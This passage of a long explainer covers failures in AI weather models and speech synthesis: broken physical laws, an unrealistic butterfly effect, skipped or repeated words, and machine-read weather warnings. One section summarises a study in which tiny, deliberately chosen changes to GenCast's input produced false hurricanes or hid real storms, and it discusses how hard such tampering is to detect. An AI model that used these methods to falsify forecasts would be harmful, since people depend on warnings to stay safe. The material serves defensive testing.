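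Testing a model on events withheld from its training takes far more computation than scoring existing forecasts, because the model must be retrained for each set of withheld events. It also requires the training code. Zhang told Physics World that large technology companies are developing some of the newest models and have not made them public, so only the companies could run the test on those models.

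## Physical laws and false observations in AI weather models

Weather forecast scores usually compare one quantity at a time, such as the temperature over Paris three days ahead, with what happened. A model can do well on these scores and still predict a physically impossible atmosphere, such as one where air appears from nowhere. It can also be accurate with ordinary observations but make large errors when someone has tampered with its input. Researchers can test for both failures without waiting for a record-breaking heatwave or storm.

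### Rules for a possible atmosphere

Because an AI weather model learns from past weather instead of solving equations, its forecasts may obey physical laws only approximately. Several of the laws are easy to state:

- The total mass of dry air stays the same.
- Over the whole globe, rain and snow equal evaporation minus any increase in the water held in the air.
- The atmosphere's total energy changes only by the net energy that enters or leaves through its top and the Earth's surface.
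- Humidity and rainfall are never negative.

Wind and pressure also have to fit together, at least outside the tropics and above the lowest kilometre or so. A pressure difference pushes air towards the low, while the Earth's rotation deflects it sideways. The two effects nearly balance when the wind blows along the lines of equal pressure, which meteorologists call geostrophic balance. The wind speed is then

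v = Δp / (ρ f Δx),

where Δp is the pressure difference over a distance Δx, ρ is the density of the air and f is the strength of the rotation effect at that latitude. At 45 degrees north, f is about 0.000103 per second. If the density is 1.1 kilograms per cubic metre, a difference of 1,000 pascals over 500 kilometres gives a wind of about 18 metres per second. A forecast that combined this pressure pattern with a steady wind of 9 metres per second would be inconsistent, even if its average errors in wind and pressure were both small.

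In 2024 Bonavita found that AI models struggled to represent this balance, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

### How fast small differences grow

Two forecasts that start from almost identical states should soon drift apart. In regions with thunderstorms, tiny differences can completely rearrange the clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread and grow until, after about two weeks, even the largest weather patterns no longer match. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, however good the observations.

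Researchers track the growth by squaring the differences in wind between forecasts. At today's level of uncertainty about the initial state, this squared difference grows about 5.5-fold a day in ICON, a German physics-based model. In the real atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster at first, so each improvement in observations gains less time than the one before. If the squared difference always grew 5.5-fold a day, making the initial error 1,000 times smaller would make the squared difference start a million times smaller, and it would take ln(1,000,000) / ln(5.5), or about 8 days, to reach today's starting level. Each further thousandfold improvement would gain another 8 days, without limit.

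Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather lacked this faster growth. They started forecasts from states that differed by only 0.1% of today's estimated uncertainty. Over three days, the squared difference in Pangu-Weather only tripled, and ended about 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. If Pangu-Weather's error growth were realistic, better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely.

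Newer models have not solved the problem. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, small differences did not grow rapidly. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise, an artefact of the computer's arithmetic. In ICON the differences grew mainly where rain was falling, whereas the noise was spread fairly evenly. When Selz and Craig ran FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, the rapid growth disappeared. Since the models' size and design made little difference, they suspect the training data, which are too coarse to contain individual thunderstorms.

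Chen and colleagues tested ensembles with realistic levels of uncertainty, which is closer to how forecasters use them. Differences between forecasts at scales of 4,000 kilometres and above grew realistically in AIFS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and the ensemble version of NeuralGCM. At about 400 kilometres, NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the expected difference and never caught up. The other three started with roughly the full amount, so the test couldn't show whether smaller initial differences would have grown to that level.

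The team also examined how wind energy moves between large and small weather features. Overall, energy should pass from smaller features to larger ones, as it did in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and in NeuralGCM, but not in the other three AI models. AIFS and GenCast also built up extra energy in their smallest features. Chen and colleagues used the first version of the AIFS ensemble, so version 2 may behave differently. All three studies started their forecasts from the same date, June 26, 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. The agreement across models is convincing, but the exact growth rates could differ on other days.

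### Restoring conservation after each step

The simplest remedy is to correct the model's output before it becomes the input for the next step. Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, added four corrections to FuXi, in a fixed order:

1. Set negative humidity and rainfall to zero.
2. Adjust humidity so that the mass of dry air matches its initial value.
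3. Rescale rainfall so that the global water budget balances.
4. Adjust temperature so that the global energy budget balances.

A hypothetical world of four regions of equal area illustrates the rainfall correction. If evaporation averages 0.8 millimetres over six hours and the water held in the air increases by 0.1 millimetres, rain must average 0.7 millimetres.

| Region | Model's rain (mm) | After setting negatives to 0 | After rescaling |
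|---|---|---|---|
| Polar ice | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Desert | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 |
| Temperate land | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Tropical ocean | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Removing the negative value raises the average, because it adds water that the model had not predicted. The next correction multiplies every region's rain by 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875, which balances the budget but does not put the rain in the right place. If the desert was dry, its false drizzle has only shrunk from 0.3 to 0.26 millimetres, and a forecast that was correct for the tropical ocean would now be too low.

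The correction helps more during training. A model that predicts drizzle over deserts predicts too much rain in total, so the rescaling reduces its rain everywhere and increases its error in wet regions. To reduce this error, training adjusts the model to predict less drizzle. Developers therefore have to retrain a model with the corrections in place rather than add them to a finished one.

The humidity correction should be applied only below a certain height. Without corrections, FuXi's dry-air mass was off by about 2 parts in 100,000. Near the ground, where water might make up 1% of the air, correcting this error changes humidity by only about 0.2%. High up, water might make up 1 part in 100,000, and the same correction could remove more water than the air contains. Sha and colleagues therefore corrected humidity only below the 600-hectopascal level, about 4 kilometres up.

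The corrections reduced the error in dry-air mass by 80% to 95%; limited numerical precision prevented a perfect result. The imbalance in the water budget fell from about a billion kilograms to a thousand or less. False drizzle over places like the Sahara and the South Pole largely disappeared. On a score for daily rain, the uncorrected FuXi was about 20% worse than ECMWF's physics-based forecast one and two days ahead. The corrected version was only slightly worse for the first three days and then 5% to 7% better.

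Gains in other variables were smaller and appeared mostly after the fourth day. According to the paper's conclusion, the corrections brought improvements of typically 5%, and up to 10% for humidity. But those figures compare the corrected FuXi with the physics-based forecast, and the uncorrected version had already achieved most of that improvement. The corrections lengthened the main stage of training modestly, from 50 to 60 minutes per pass through the data. They did not reduce blurring, because a forecast can have the right total energy and still lack small, intense features.

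### Keeping a physics-based core

A hybrid model uses equations for the processes that physicists can calculate well and machine learning for the rest. In NeuralGCM, a conventional solver computes the large-scale winds, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds, rain and radiation, which are too small or complicated for the solver. This physical structure, which purely learned models lack, probably helps explain why NeuralGCM correctly simulated the transfer of energy to larger scales.

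The core does not guarantee realistic behaviour in the learned part. Rapid error growth starts in thunderstorms, which NeuralGCM simulates with its neural network, and Selz and Craig found the same failure in NeuralGCM as in purely learned models. Its ensemble version also adds random noise to the initial state, and at scales below about 400 kilometres this noise doesn't resemble balanced atmospheric motion. The solver also requires NeuralGCM to calculate every hour instead of every 6 or 12, and limits the ensemble version's finest grid to 1.4 degrees, or about 155 kilometres at the equator.

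NeuralGCM has contributed to monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers, but hybrids have progressed slowly in climate modelling. Gavin describes most as still experimental, partly because learned components sometimes fail or give nonsense and are hard to connect to older Fortran programs.

### Accuracy without strict conservation

A forecast can be useful without obeying every physical law. Sha and colleagues themselves note that forecasts that violate conservation are not necessarily inaccurate. Uncorrected FuXi beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast on most measures over ten days. ERA5, the standard training data, also doesn't conserve mass and energy exactly. A farmer deciding whether to harvest on Thursday can use an accurate rain forecast even if the model's global water budget doesn't balance.

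The missing butterfly effect also matters less in daily forecasting than it may seem. Selz and Craig (2023) found that Pangu-Weather's error growth was mostly realistic at today's level of uncertainty. On average, the butterfly effect would become dominant only if initial errors fell to 10% to 20% of their present size. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) argues that the missing effect and the models' accuracy have the same underlying cause. A connection is plausible, because training a model to minimise error does little to reward tracking details that it can't predict.

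The case for strict conservation is stronger for long simulations. Uncorrected FuXi had an energy imbalance of about 10^16 watts, or roughly 20 watts for each square metre of the Earth. If the imbalance always had the same sign, it would warm the atmosphere by about 0.17 °C a day, which adds up to under 2 °C in a ten-day forecast but more than 60 °C in a year. In practice much of the imbalance cancels out, but even a small error that always has the same sign can ruin a climate simulation. Gavin also reports many cases of learned models that score well on familiar conditions but fail to conserve energy when researchers impose a change.

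Some decisions also require realistic error growth. An agency that used Pangu-Weather to estimate the value of more precise satellites would greatly overestimate how far ahead those satellites could extend forecasts. So for forecasts of up to ten days, accuracy against observations should count for more than strict conservation, but good scores over that period don't justify using the same model for climate or for planning future observations.

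### A false hurricane from slightly altered data

Obeying physical laws would not protect a model from false input, because a forecast can follow consistently from a false starting point. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, made GenCast predict extreme weather that never happened and miss extreme weather that did. They assumed an attacker with these abilities:

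- The attacker has a full copy of the model. This is realistic for GenCast and many others, since their developers have published them.
- The attacker can slightly alter the initial state all over the globe. The researchers treated this as a stand-in for control of one polar-orbiting satellite, which passes over nearly every place twice a day.
- For each variable, the changes average zero and add very little noise. The limit was 0.25% of the typical error in the short forecast that helps form the initial state.

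The paper describes the attack as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiment this limit applied to the amount of added noise, not the number of altered values.

The researchers chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and a random time in 2022 for each. They altered the data from two days before that time and counted a forecast as extreme if its departure from normal exceeded a threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum departures.

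| Forecast | Average noise needed for a false extreme | Average effect at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second stronger |
| Temperature | About 0.08% | 24.6 °C hotter |
| Rain over 12 hours | Under 0.05% | 221 millimetres more |

They also hid three real events by altering data from two and a half days before each peak. GenCast's altered forecast of Cyclone Amphan in 2020 showed the storm dropping its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land, which would look plausible to a forecaster. Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. The attempt to hide the 2006 European heatwave was less convincing because the forecast showed summer temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.

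The experiment shows a serious weakness in GenCast, but it doesn't show that anyone could exploit it through a satellite. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished initial state, whereas an attacker would have to alter observations before a weather centre combined them with millions of others. Combining them could weaken or distort the changes, which the attacker would also have to calculate before the final initial state existed. Weather centres issue new forecasts several times a day, so the attacker would probably have to keep altering observations across many forecasts. The researchers acknowledge this problem, but suggest that spreading smaller changes over time might make the attack harder to detect.

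The study tested GenCast on a coarse one-degree grid and did not run the same attack on a physics-based model, so its results don't show how much more vulnerable AI forecasts are than physics-based ones.

### Ordinary sensor faults

Even without an attacker, sensors can drift, stick at one value, add noise or stop reporting. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight such faults in data on air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. Some forecasting models with low errors on clean data became much worse when a sensor failed, and the best model on clean data was not always the best under faults. Adversarial training was among the most effective remedies where wrong values caused most of the damage. For traffic, where missing data mattered most, training on other simulated faults helped more.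 None of these were weather models, so the results don't show that weather models would fail, but they are a reason to test them in the same way.

Ordinary faults tend to be large but confined to a few instruments. The attack used minute changes in many places, all chosen to push the forecast in the same direction. GenCast's initial state contains more than 5 million values. Suppose a small change to any one of them shifts the forecast by the same tiny step, up or down. If 5 million changes all push upwards, the total shift is 5 million steps. If their directions are random, most cancel out, and the typical total is √5,000,000, or about 2,200 steps. The chosen changes then shift the forecast about 2,200 times as far as random noise of the same size. GenCast can therefore respond too weakly to tiny random differences and still be very sensitive to chosen ones.

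### Detecting a false forecast

Weather centres check whether each observation agrees with its neighbours, with earlier readings and with the best available estimate. Suppose a centre rejects any temperature more than 3 °C from its estimate, and the typical error is 1 °C. It would reject a reading that a faulty thermometer put 10 °C too high, but it wouldn't notice an added error of 0.25% of the typical error, or 0.0025 °C. Global conservation checks wouldn't help much either, since changes that average zero barely affect the totals.

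Imgrund and colleagues also tried a statistical test that checks for extra noise across the whole initial state. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the normal amount of noise was constant and exactly known. The test still detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. It measured only the total amount of noise, so a test that checked for suspicious patterns might do better.

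Ensembles offer less protection than their size suggests. The false extremes appeared in the median of five GenCast forecasts because all five started from the same altered data. Adding more forecasts from the same data would not make them independent, and close agreement among them could make a false warning look more certain. Comparing a forecast with earlier ones is more useful because a hurricane that suddenly appears in one run should raise suspicion, although an attacker could introduce it gradually.

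An independent physics-based forecast is probably the best of these checks, because changes designed for GenCast should have less effect on a model that works differently. Imgrund and colleagues object that a centre that runs the second model only after an extreme forecast would never discover a hidden storm. This objection doesn't apply to ECMWF, which runs both kinds of model every day. But even another centre's forecast could be based on the false data, because many centres use the same satellites.

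Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the two kinds of model often disagree when there has been no attack, and the AI model may be the correct one. If the models disagreed about an extreme event once a month by chance, and an attack happened once in ten years, only 1 in 121 disagreements would come from an attack. Forecasters should therefore treat a disagreement as a reason to check the observations, not as proof of tampering.

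Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI forecasts unless centres can fully trust their data. An attack on finished initial states is not enough evidence for such a delay, which would give up more accurate forecasts to avoid a threat that nobody has demonstrated in practice. Restricting a centre to trusted satellites would also make its forecasts less accurate. Their proposal that developers test new models against such attacks is easier to defend. Adversarial training might make the attacks harder, but Imgrund and colleagues expect it to require a great deal of computation for models of this size or to reduce accuracy when there is no attack.

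## Speech synthesis that skips, repeats or invents words

In the United States, many weather warnings reach the public through a synthetic voice. An accurate warning can still mislead people if the voice leaves out a word. Speech models trained on recordings have repeatedly failed to read text word for word, often when people can read the same text aloud without difficulty.

### How a model turns text into speech

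A typical text-to-speech system of the late 2010s worked in three stages:

1. Software converts the text into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. "Two", for example, has two phonemes, a T and a vowel.
2. A model converts the phonemes into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment. The chart consists of frames that each cover about 12 milliseconds.
3. Another model, the vocoder, converts the spectrogram into sound.

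Words get lost in the second stage. A second of speech has more than 80 frames but only 10 to 15 phonemes, and the text doesn't show how long each phoneme should last, so the model has to work out the text-speech alignment, the match between each part of the text and the stretch of audio in which it is spoken.

Models such as Google's Tacotron 2 learn the alignment through a mechanism called attention. For each new frame, the model gives every phoneme a weight, and the phoneme with the largest weight is roughly the one the frame will contain. The largest weight should move steadily through the text, but nothing forces it to.

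Repeated words are especially difficult. Suppose the text is "zero zero zero zero" and the model has just finished the second "zero". All four look alike, so the largest weight may land on the fourth, which skips a word, or on the first, which repeats one. These models are also autoregressive, meaning they generate each frame partly from earlier frames, so one mistake can lead to more.

### The test on 50 hard sentences

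*FastSpeech* (Ren, Qin and colleagues, 2019) removed attention between text and audio. Its model predicts how many frames each phoneme should last, then copies the phoneme's internal representation that many times. If four phonemes have predicted durations of 2, 2, 3 and 1 frames, the copied sequence is phonemes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. The model then generates all eight frames at once. It can't return to an earlier phoneme or skip one whose predicted duration is at least one frame.

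To get each phoneme's duration, the researchers ran an older attention-based model on recordings with known transcripts and counted how many frames it matched to that phoneme.

The robustness test used 50 sentences that are particularly hard for text-to-speech. Some are single letters, and others contain file paths, error codes or long strings of digits. One begins "22222222 hello 22222222". Tacotron 2 skipped or repeated words in 12 sentences, a model called Transformer TTS did so in 17, and FastSpeech did so in none.

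The result doesn't prove that FastSpeech never fails. A system that failed on 5.8% of such sentences would still have a 5% chance of getting through 50 without an error. *ProDiff* (2022) ran a similar test on newer models, each trained separately on two sets of recordings. It reports that FastSpeech 2, the successor to FastSpeech, made a few errors.

| Model | Sentences with errors, Ren and colleagues | *ProDiff*, LJSpeech recordings | *ProDiff*, LibriTTS recordings |
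|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer TTS | 17 of 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tacotron 2 | 12 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| FastSpeech | 0 of 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| FastSpeech 2 | Not tested | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

Explicit durations greatly reduced the problem. Some errors remained, perhaps because a model can give a phoneme enough frames and still pronounce it unclearly.

### Forcing the alignment to move forward

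Other researchers kept attention but made it monotonic, meaning it can only move forward through the text. At each frame, the model either stays on the current phoneme or advances to the next. *VALL-E R* (2024) explains that this rule prevents the model from skipping or repeating phonemes.

Some versions apply this rule only on average. Suppose a model starts on the first phoneme and has a 50% chance of advancing at each frame. At the second frame, its weights on the first two phonemes are 0.5 each, and at the third, its weights on the first three are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average position moves steadily forward, but if the model picked a phoneme separately for each frame, it would pick the second phoneme and then return to the first 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.25). *Continuous Autoregressive Modeling with Stochastic Monotonic Alignment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) notes this weakness and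 addresses it by making the model choose definitely between staying and advancing during training.

### Why the fault returned

Many recent systems generate speech the way a language model generates text. A neural audio codec compresses recordings into tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of codes, and the model learns to predict the next audio token from the text and the earlier tokens. This approach can use very large collections of recordings, produces natural speech and can imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of audio. It also needs no separate model of how long each sound lasts.

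Removing the duration model also removed its protection against skipped and repeated words. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment*, found that LLM-based speech models learn to align text with speech in their attention layers without being explicitly trained to, but that the alignment doesn't always move forward through the text. The models also choose each token partly at random, so they can speak the same text correctly one time and wrongly the next. The faults include missing words, repeated words, loops and endless silence.

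The team at Nvidia trained a model with two additions that encourage the alignment to move forward. One of them, the attention prior, multiplies the attention weights by a fixed pattern that favours the start of the text at the start of the audio and the end of the text at the end of the audio. The pattern depends on the length of the finished audio, which is unknown when the model is in use, so the team applied the prior in full for the first 8,000 training steps and faded it out by step 15,000.

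The other addition is an alignment loss, which penalises the model unless its attention is likely to pass through the whole text in order. In a simplified example with two phonemes and three frames, the acceptable paths are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 2. Suppose the model gives the first phoneme a probability of 0.9 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the second phoneme a probability of 0.8 in the third.

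- Each path has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36, so together they have 0.72. The loss is −ln(0.72), or 0.33.
- If the attention drifts back in the third frame and gives the second phoneme only 0.2, the total falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.71.

Training lowers this loss, which makes backward steps less likely but doesn't rule them out. When the researchers used the alignment loss without the prior, the attention moved forward but didn't match the audio, and the model produced no speech.

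They tested the model on 100 difficult texts, many with repeated words. Word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted in a transcript, divided by the number of words in the reference text. The table's figures for added characters are the published total minus the other kinds of error.

| Training | Word error rate | Characters left out | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
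| Neither addition | 15.05% | 4.19% | 3.28% |
| Prior only | 13.04% | 2.61% | 3.47% |
| Prior and alignment loss | 9.22% | 1.82% | 1.24% |

The prior alone reduced omissions but not additions, which include repeated words. Adding the alignment loss reduced both. However, an error rate of 9.22% still means about one error in every eleven words, which is far too high for reading out a telephone number.

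### Preference training and guidance

*Koel-TTS* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2025) kept both additions and added two more remedies. In preference training, the model generates six recordings of each text. A speech recogniser measures how closely each recording matches the text, and another program measures how closely the voice matches the intended speaker. Training then makes the model more likely to produce recordings like the best one and less likely to produce ones like the worst. The researchers used about 50,000 ordinary texts and 800 difficult ones full of repeated words and alliteration.

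Guidance works while the model is speaking. The model scores each possible next token twice, once with the text and voice sample and once without them. The final score is

γ × (score with them) + (1 − γ) × (score without them),

and the researchers set γ to 2.5. Suppose the right token scores 2 with the text and voice sample and 1 without, while a wrong one scores 1 and 1.5. The combined scores are 3.5 and 0.25. If these are the only two options, the chance of choosing the right token rises from 73% to 96%. Guidance magnifies the difference that the text makes, so the model is less likely to continue with sounds that merely fit the audio so far.

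The team tested the English model on 180 sentences with speakers absent from its training data, and repeated the test five times.

| Version | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Human recordings | 1.83% |
| Model before either remedy | 4.02% |
| With preference training | 1.90% |
| With guidance | 1.37% |
| With both | 1.42% |

Neekhara's earlier model scored 3.28% on the same test. Combining the remedies didn't lower the word error rate further, although it made the voice slightly more like the intended speaker. The test used mostly ordinary sentences from audiobooks, so these results aren't comparable with the 9.22% on difficult texts.

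### Names, numbers, long passages and other languages

Work published in 2026 extends these remedies to other models and kinds of text. Both Nvidia models process text and audio in separate networks, which makes the alignment between text and audio easy to find and train. Many current systems use a single decoder network that handles both as one sequence. *AlignDPO* (2026) adapts the approach to such systems by adding an alignment loss to preference training, with the aim of reducing invented content.

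Preference training usually relies on judgments of whole recordings, though the error may be in a single name or number. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization For Llm-based Text-to-speech* describes a method that rewards individual tokens instead. It reports 54% fewer character errors and a 39% improvement in accuracy on difficult Japanese, where a written character can have several pronunciations. These are relative gains, so they don't show how many errors remain.

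Developers can also make the text easier to read aloud. *Ready to Speak* (2026) trains language models to write text that suits a synthetic voice, whichever speech system reads it. A model could write "five milligrams" instead of "5 mg". But a language model that rewrites a sentence can also change its meaning, and the speech system would then accurately read the wrong text.

A model has more chances to skip or repeat words in a long passage. Neekhara's model could generate at most about 20 seconds of audio at once, and a 70-word emergency message takes 30 to 40 seconds. One remedy is to divide the text at natural pauses, so that a mistake can't spread beyond one part. *Exploring an Inter-Pausal Unit (IPU) based Approach for Indic End-to-End TTS Systems* (2024) used this method for Indian languages and found that it also gave the speech richer intonation. Explicit durations reduced skipped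 and repeated words in these languages too, which is encouraging for languages with fewer recordings. Hussain and colleagues tested Koel-TTS in six languages, but all were European, and even Italian, which had the least training data, had 131 hours.

### What strict alignment costs in naturalness

Image classifiers often lose accuracy on ordinary images when developers make them robust, and speech models might similarly lose naturalness. *VALL-E R* argues that strict monotonic attention makes it much harder for a model to use the wider context, because the model attends to only one part of the text at a time. A good reader uses that context to say "You're leaving tomorrow?", because the question mark affects how the earlier words should sound.

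The evidence suggests that FastSpeech loses little speech quality. Ren and colleagues asked listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5. FastSpeech scored 3.84 and the attention-based Transformer TTS 3.88, a difference well within the margin of error. FastSpeech also generated its spectrograms about 270 times faster. It may have lost little quality partly because it processes the whole sentence before assigning any durations, so each phoneme's representation can already contain information about a question mark at the end.

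*Continuous Autoregressive Modeling* says that monotonic alignment often improves naturalness as well as accuracy. Koel-TTS, which was trained to keep its alignment moving forward, scored 4.05 for naturalness against 3.94 for human recordings. Robust alignment is therefore compatible with natural speech, but it may not have caused the high rating, because the model differs from its predecessors in many other ways.

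All these ratings come from short, neutral sentences. An actor may deliberately stammer or repeat a word, and a strict model could be worse at imitating that. For a dosage instruction or a flood warning, avoiding a missing word would be worth even a noticeable loss of naturalness.

### One wrong word in a low error rate

Word error rate counts every word equally, whatever its importance. The table shows possible errors in an 11-word dosage instruction and a 14-word evacuation notice.

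| Text | Error in the audio | Word error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than two tablets in twenty four hours | "Not" is missing | 1/11 = 9% | Reverses the instruction |
| The same | "Ten" replaces "two" | 1/11 = 9% | Raises the limit fivefold |
| The same | "Take" occurs three times | 2/11 = 18% | Sounds odd but keeps its meaning |
| Residents of Mill Road should not return home until officials say it is safe | "Not" is missing | 1/14 = 7% | Sends people back into danger |

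Word error rate can give a harmless error a worse score than a dangerous one, and averaging over many messages hides the dangerous errors even more. Suppose two systems each read 1,000 notices of 14 words. One drops a single "not", which could get somebody killed, and its word error rate is 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%. The other repeats the word "of" once in each of 100 notices, which is harmless, but its rate is 0.7%, or 100 times higher.

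Even a low word error rate can affect many messages. If each word had an independent 1.4% chance of being wrong, a 14-word notice would contain an error about 18% of the time and a 70-word message about 63% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so fewer messages would be affected, but each would contain more errors.

For safety-critical speech, a better measure is the share of messages in which every negation, number, place and time is correct. But the method Kalra and Paddock used for traffic deaths implies that a developer would need about 30,000 messages without a critical error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 30 seconds each, those messages would take 250 hours to listen to for every new version of the voice, so developers usually rely on speech recognisers instead.

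### Checking speech with a recogniser

A recogniser also makes mistakes. In the test of Koel-TTS, human recordings had a higher word error rate (1.83%) than the best synthetic speech (1.37%). The synthetic speech is unlikely to have contained a quarter fewer reading errors than the human recordings. The recogniser may have misheard accents or background noise, or some of the reference transcripts may have been wrong. Once a system scores about as well as human recordings, a further small improvement is weak evidence that it reads the text more accurately.

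The opposite mistake, passing a faulty recording, is more dangerous. Recognisers use context to distinguish similar sounds, so they may write the expected word when the audio contains something else. If a voice slurs "fifteen" so that it sounds like "fifty", a recogniser may still write "fifteen" because it fits the sentence better. The transcript then matches the text, and the check passes a recording that listeners would misunderstand.

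Homographs, which are words with the same spelling but different pronunciations, cause a similar problem. In "the wind will wind down", a voice could pronounce both words the same way. If a recogniser transcribed both as "wind", the transcript would match the text and the sentence would get a perfect score.

Using a speech recogniser in training can make a test that also relies on one less independent. Hussain and colleagues scored their English recordings with Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia. They name Parakeet as the recogniser used for preference training in one part of the paper, but OpenAI's Whisper in another. If they used Parakeet for both training and scoring, the model may have learned partly to produce speech that Parakeet transcribes well. This can't explain the whole improvement, because guidance achieved a similar score without any recogniser in its training. The researchers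 also note that accent, intonation and audio faults are hard to measure automatically.

Developers can reduce these weaknesses by using several recognisers trained on different data and having people listen wherever the transcripts differ. For critical words, they can also use a recogniser that identifies individual sounds without predicting likely words.

### Machine-read warnings on weather radio

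The US National Weather Service broadcasts forecasts and warnings around the clock on NOAA Weather Radio, a network of stations whose signal can reach more than 95% of the American population. Television and radio stations also use it as their main source of weather alerts for the Emergency Alert System, so one misread warning could reach many people who don't own a weather radio.

Until the late 1990s, staff recorded nearly every message themselves. Automation became attractive as the network grew from about 400 transmitters in 1990 to more than 960 by the end of 2006, according to the National Weather Service (2006). It was also faster. Science News' *Storm warnings take new tone of voice* reports that a computerised voice could put a severe-weather warning on the air in as little as 15 seconds, while recording one on tape took up to two minutes. A tornado moving at 40 miles per hour can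 cover more than a mile in the time saved.

The rules for today's broadcasts are in the National Weather Service's *NOAA Weather Radio All Hazards (NWR) Dissemination* (2022). A warning passes through these steps:

1. A forecast office's software produces the warning as text and schedules it.
2. A text-to-speech system converts it into audio.
3. A telephone, internet or radio link carries the audio to the transmitter.
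4. The transmitter broadcasts a digital code and an alarm tone, which switch on specially equipped receivers, and then the spoken warning.

Staff may speak live in extreme emergencies, but the instruction describes automated speech as the most effective way to broadcast warnings quickly and tells offices to automate as much as they can. Offices must have each message proofread before broadcast and must monitor the programme at least once a shift. Proofreading catches errors in the text but not in the audio, and an office that listens once a shift could easily miss a fault in a short warning.

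The errors on record mostly concern how the voice sounds. The National Weather Service acknowledges in its history of the computerised voices that the first, nicknamed Paul, caused some dissatisfaction, but it mentions no skipped or invented words. The agency introduced new voices in 2002 and an improved Paul by the end of 2016. The original Paul used DECtalk, which generates speech by rules. Such a system can mispronounce a town's name, but it works through the text in a fixed order and doesn't rely on a learned alignment between text and speech, which can fail. Replacing it with a voice based on a language model could make warnings more pleasant to hear, but could also introduce skipped, repeated or invented words, a failure that the old voice didn't have.

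Translation can also introduce errors. According to MeriTalk's *NWS Scales Back AI Weather Translations Amid Funding, Planning Gaps*, the weather service uses AI to produce written translations of warnings in five languages in about a minute, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that officials and others wanted people to review the translations. If a synthetic voice read a mistranslated warning correctly, comparing a transcript of the audio with the translated text would not reveal the mistake.

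### Recordings, dictionaries and checks before broadcast

Fixed recordings are the most dependable safeguard for sentences that rarely change, such as "Do not drive through flooded roads". A person can approve each recording once, and the broadcast will contain the same words every time. An office can also join recorded parts, so 216 recordings, covering 20 hazards, 100 places and 96 quarter-hour times, would produce 192,000 different warnings. The joins may sound unnatural, and the software could still select the wrong place. Recordings can't describe an event that nobody foresaw, such as a chemical spill at a particular factory.

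For changing text, a pronunciation dictionary can specify the phonemes for local names. When NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, announced new voices in 2002, it said that forecast offices would customise their programmes so that listeners could understand local place names. Under the 2022 instruction, staff are to watch for place names and homographs, and may adjust punctuation to help the voice pronounce names and telephone numbers. However, a dictionary doesn't stop a model from skipping a name, and it can't resolve homographs on its own because their pronunciation depends on the sentence.

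A transcription check can catch many skipped words before a warning goes out. The software would transcribe the audio, compare it with the text and require an exact match for negations, numbers, places and times. If these didn't match, it could generate the audio again, and if the second attempt also failed, alert a forecaster to read the warning live. If the software wrongly transcribed 2% of correct messages and an office broadcast 200 a day, the check would delay four correct messages a day. During a tornado, even a short delay could do more harm than a mispronounced street name.

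An office could avoid most of that delay by first broadcasting the alarm tone and a fixed recording, such as "Tornado warning. Take shelter now", while the software checks the synthetic speech that gives the details of that warning. A language-model voice would then be easier to justify, because a skipped word in the details could not remove the instruction to take shelter.

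## Synthetic voices for people who cannot speak

Someone who cannot speak may depend on a synthetic voice for every conversation. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, often leaves people unable to speak intelligibly though they can still think clearly. Casey Harrell, an American environmental advocate with ALS, could communicate 6.8 words per minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that with electrodes in his brain, he averaged 56 words per minute over nearly two years.

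A brain-computer interface records brain activity and translates it into text, sound or movements of a cursor. It can restore speech because the brain goes on sending commands to the mouth and throat even when the muscles can't carry them out. An early system by Guenther, Brumberg and colleagues (2009), in *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis*, produced only vowels. The specification for a full replacement voice has four parts:

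- It says what the user intends.
- It keeps up with conversation.
- It stays silent when the user doesn't mean to speak.
- It sounds like the user, if the user wants that.

### From electrodes to sound

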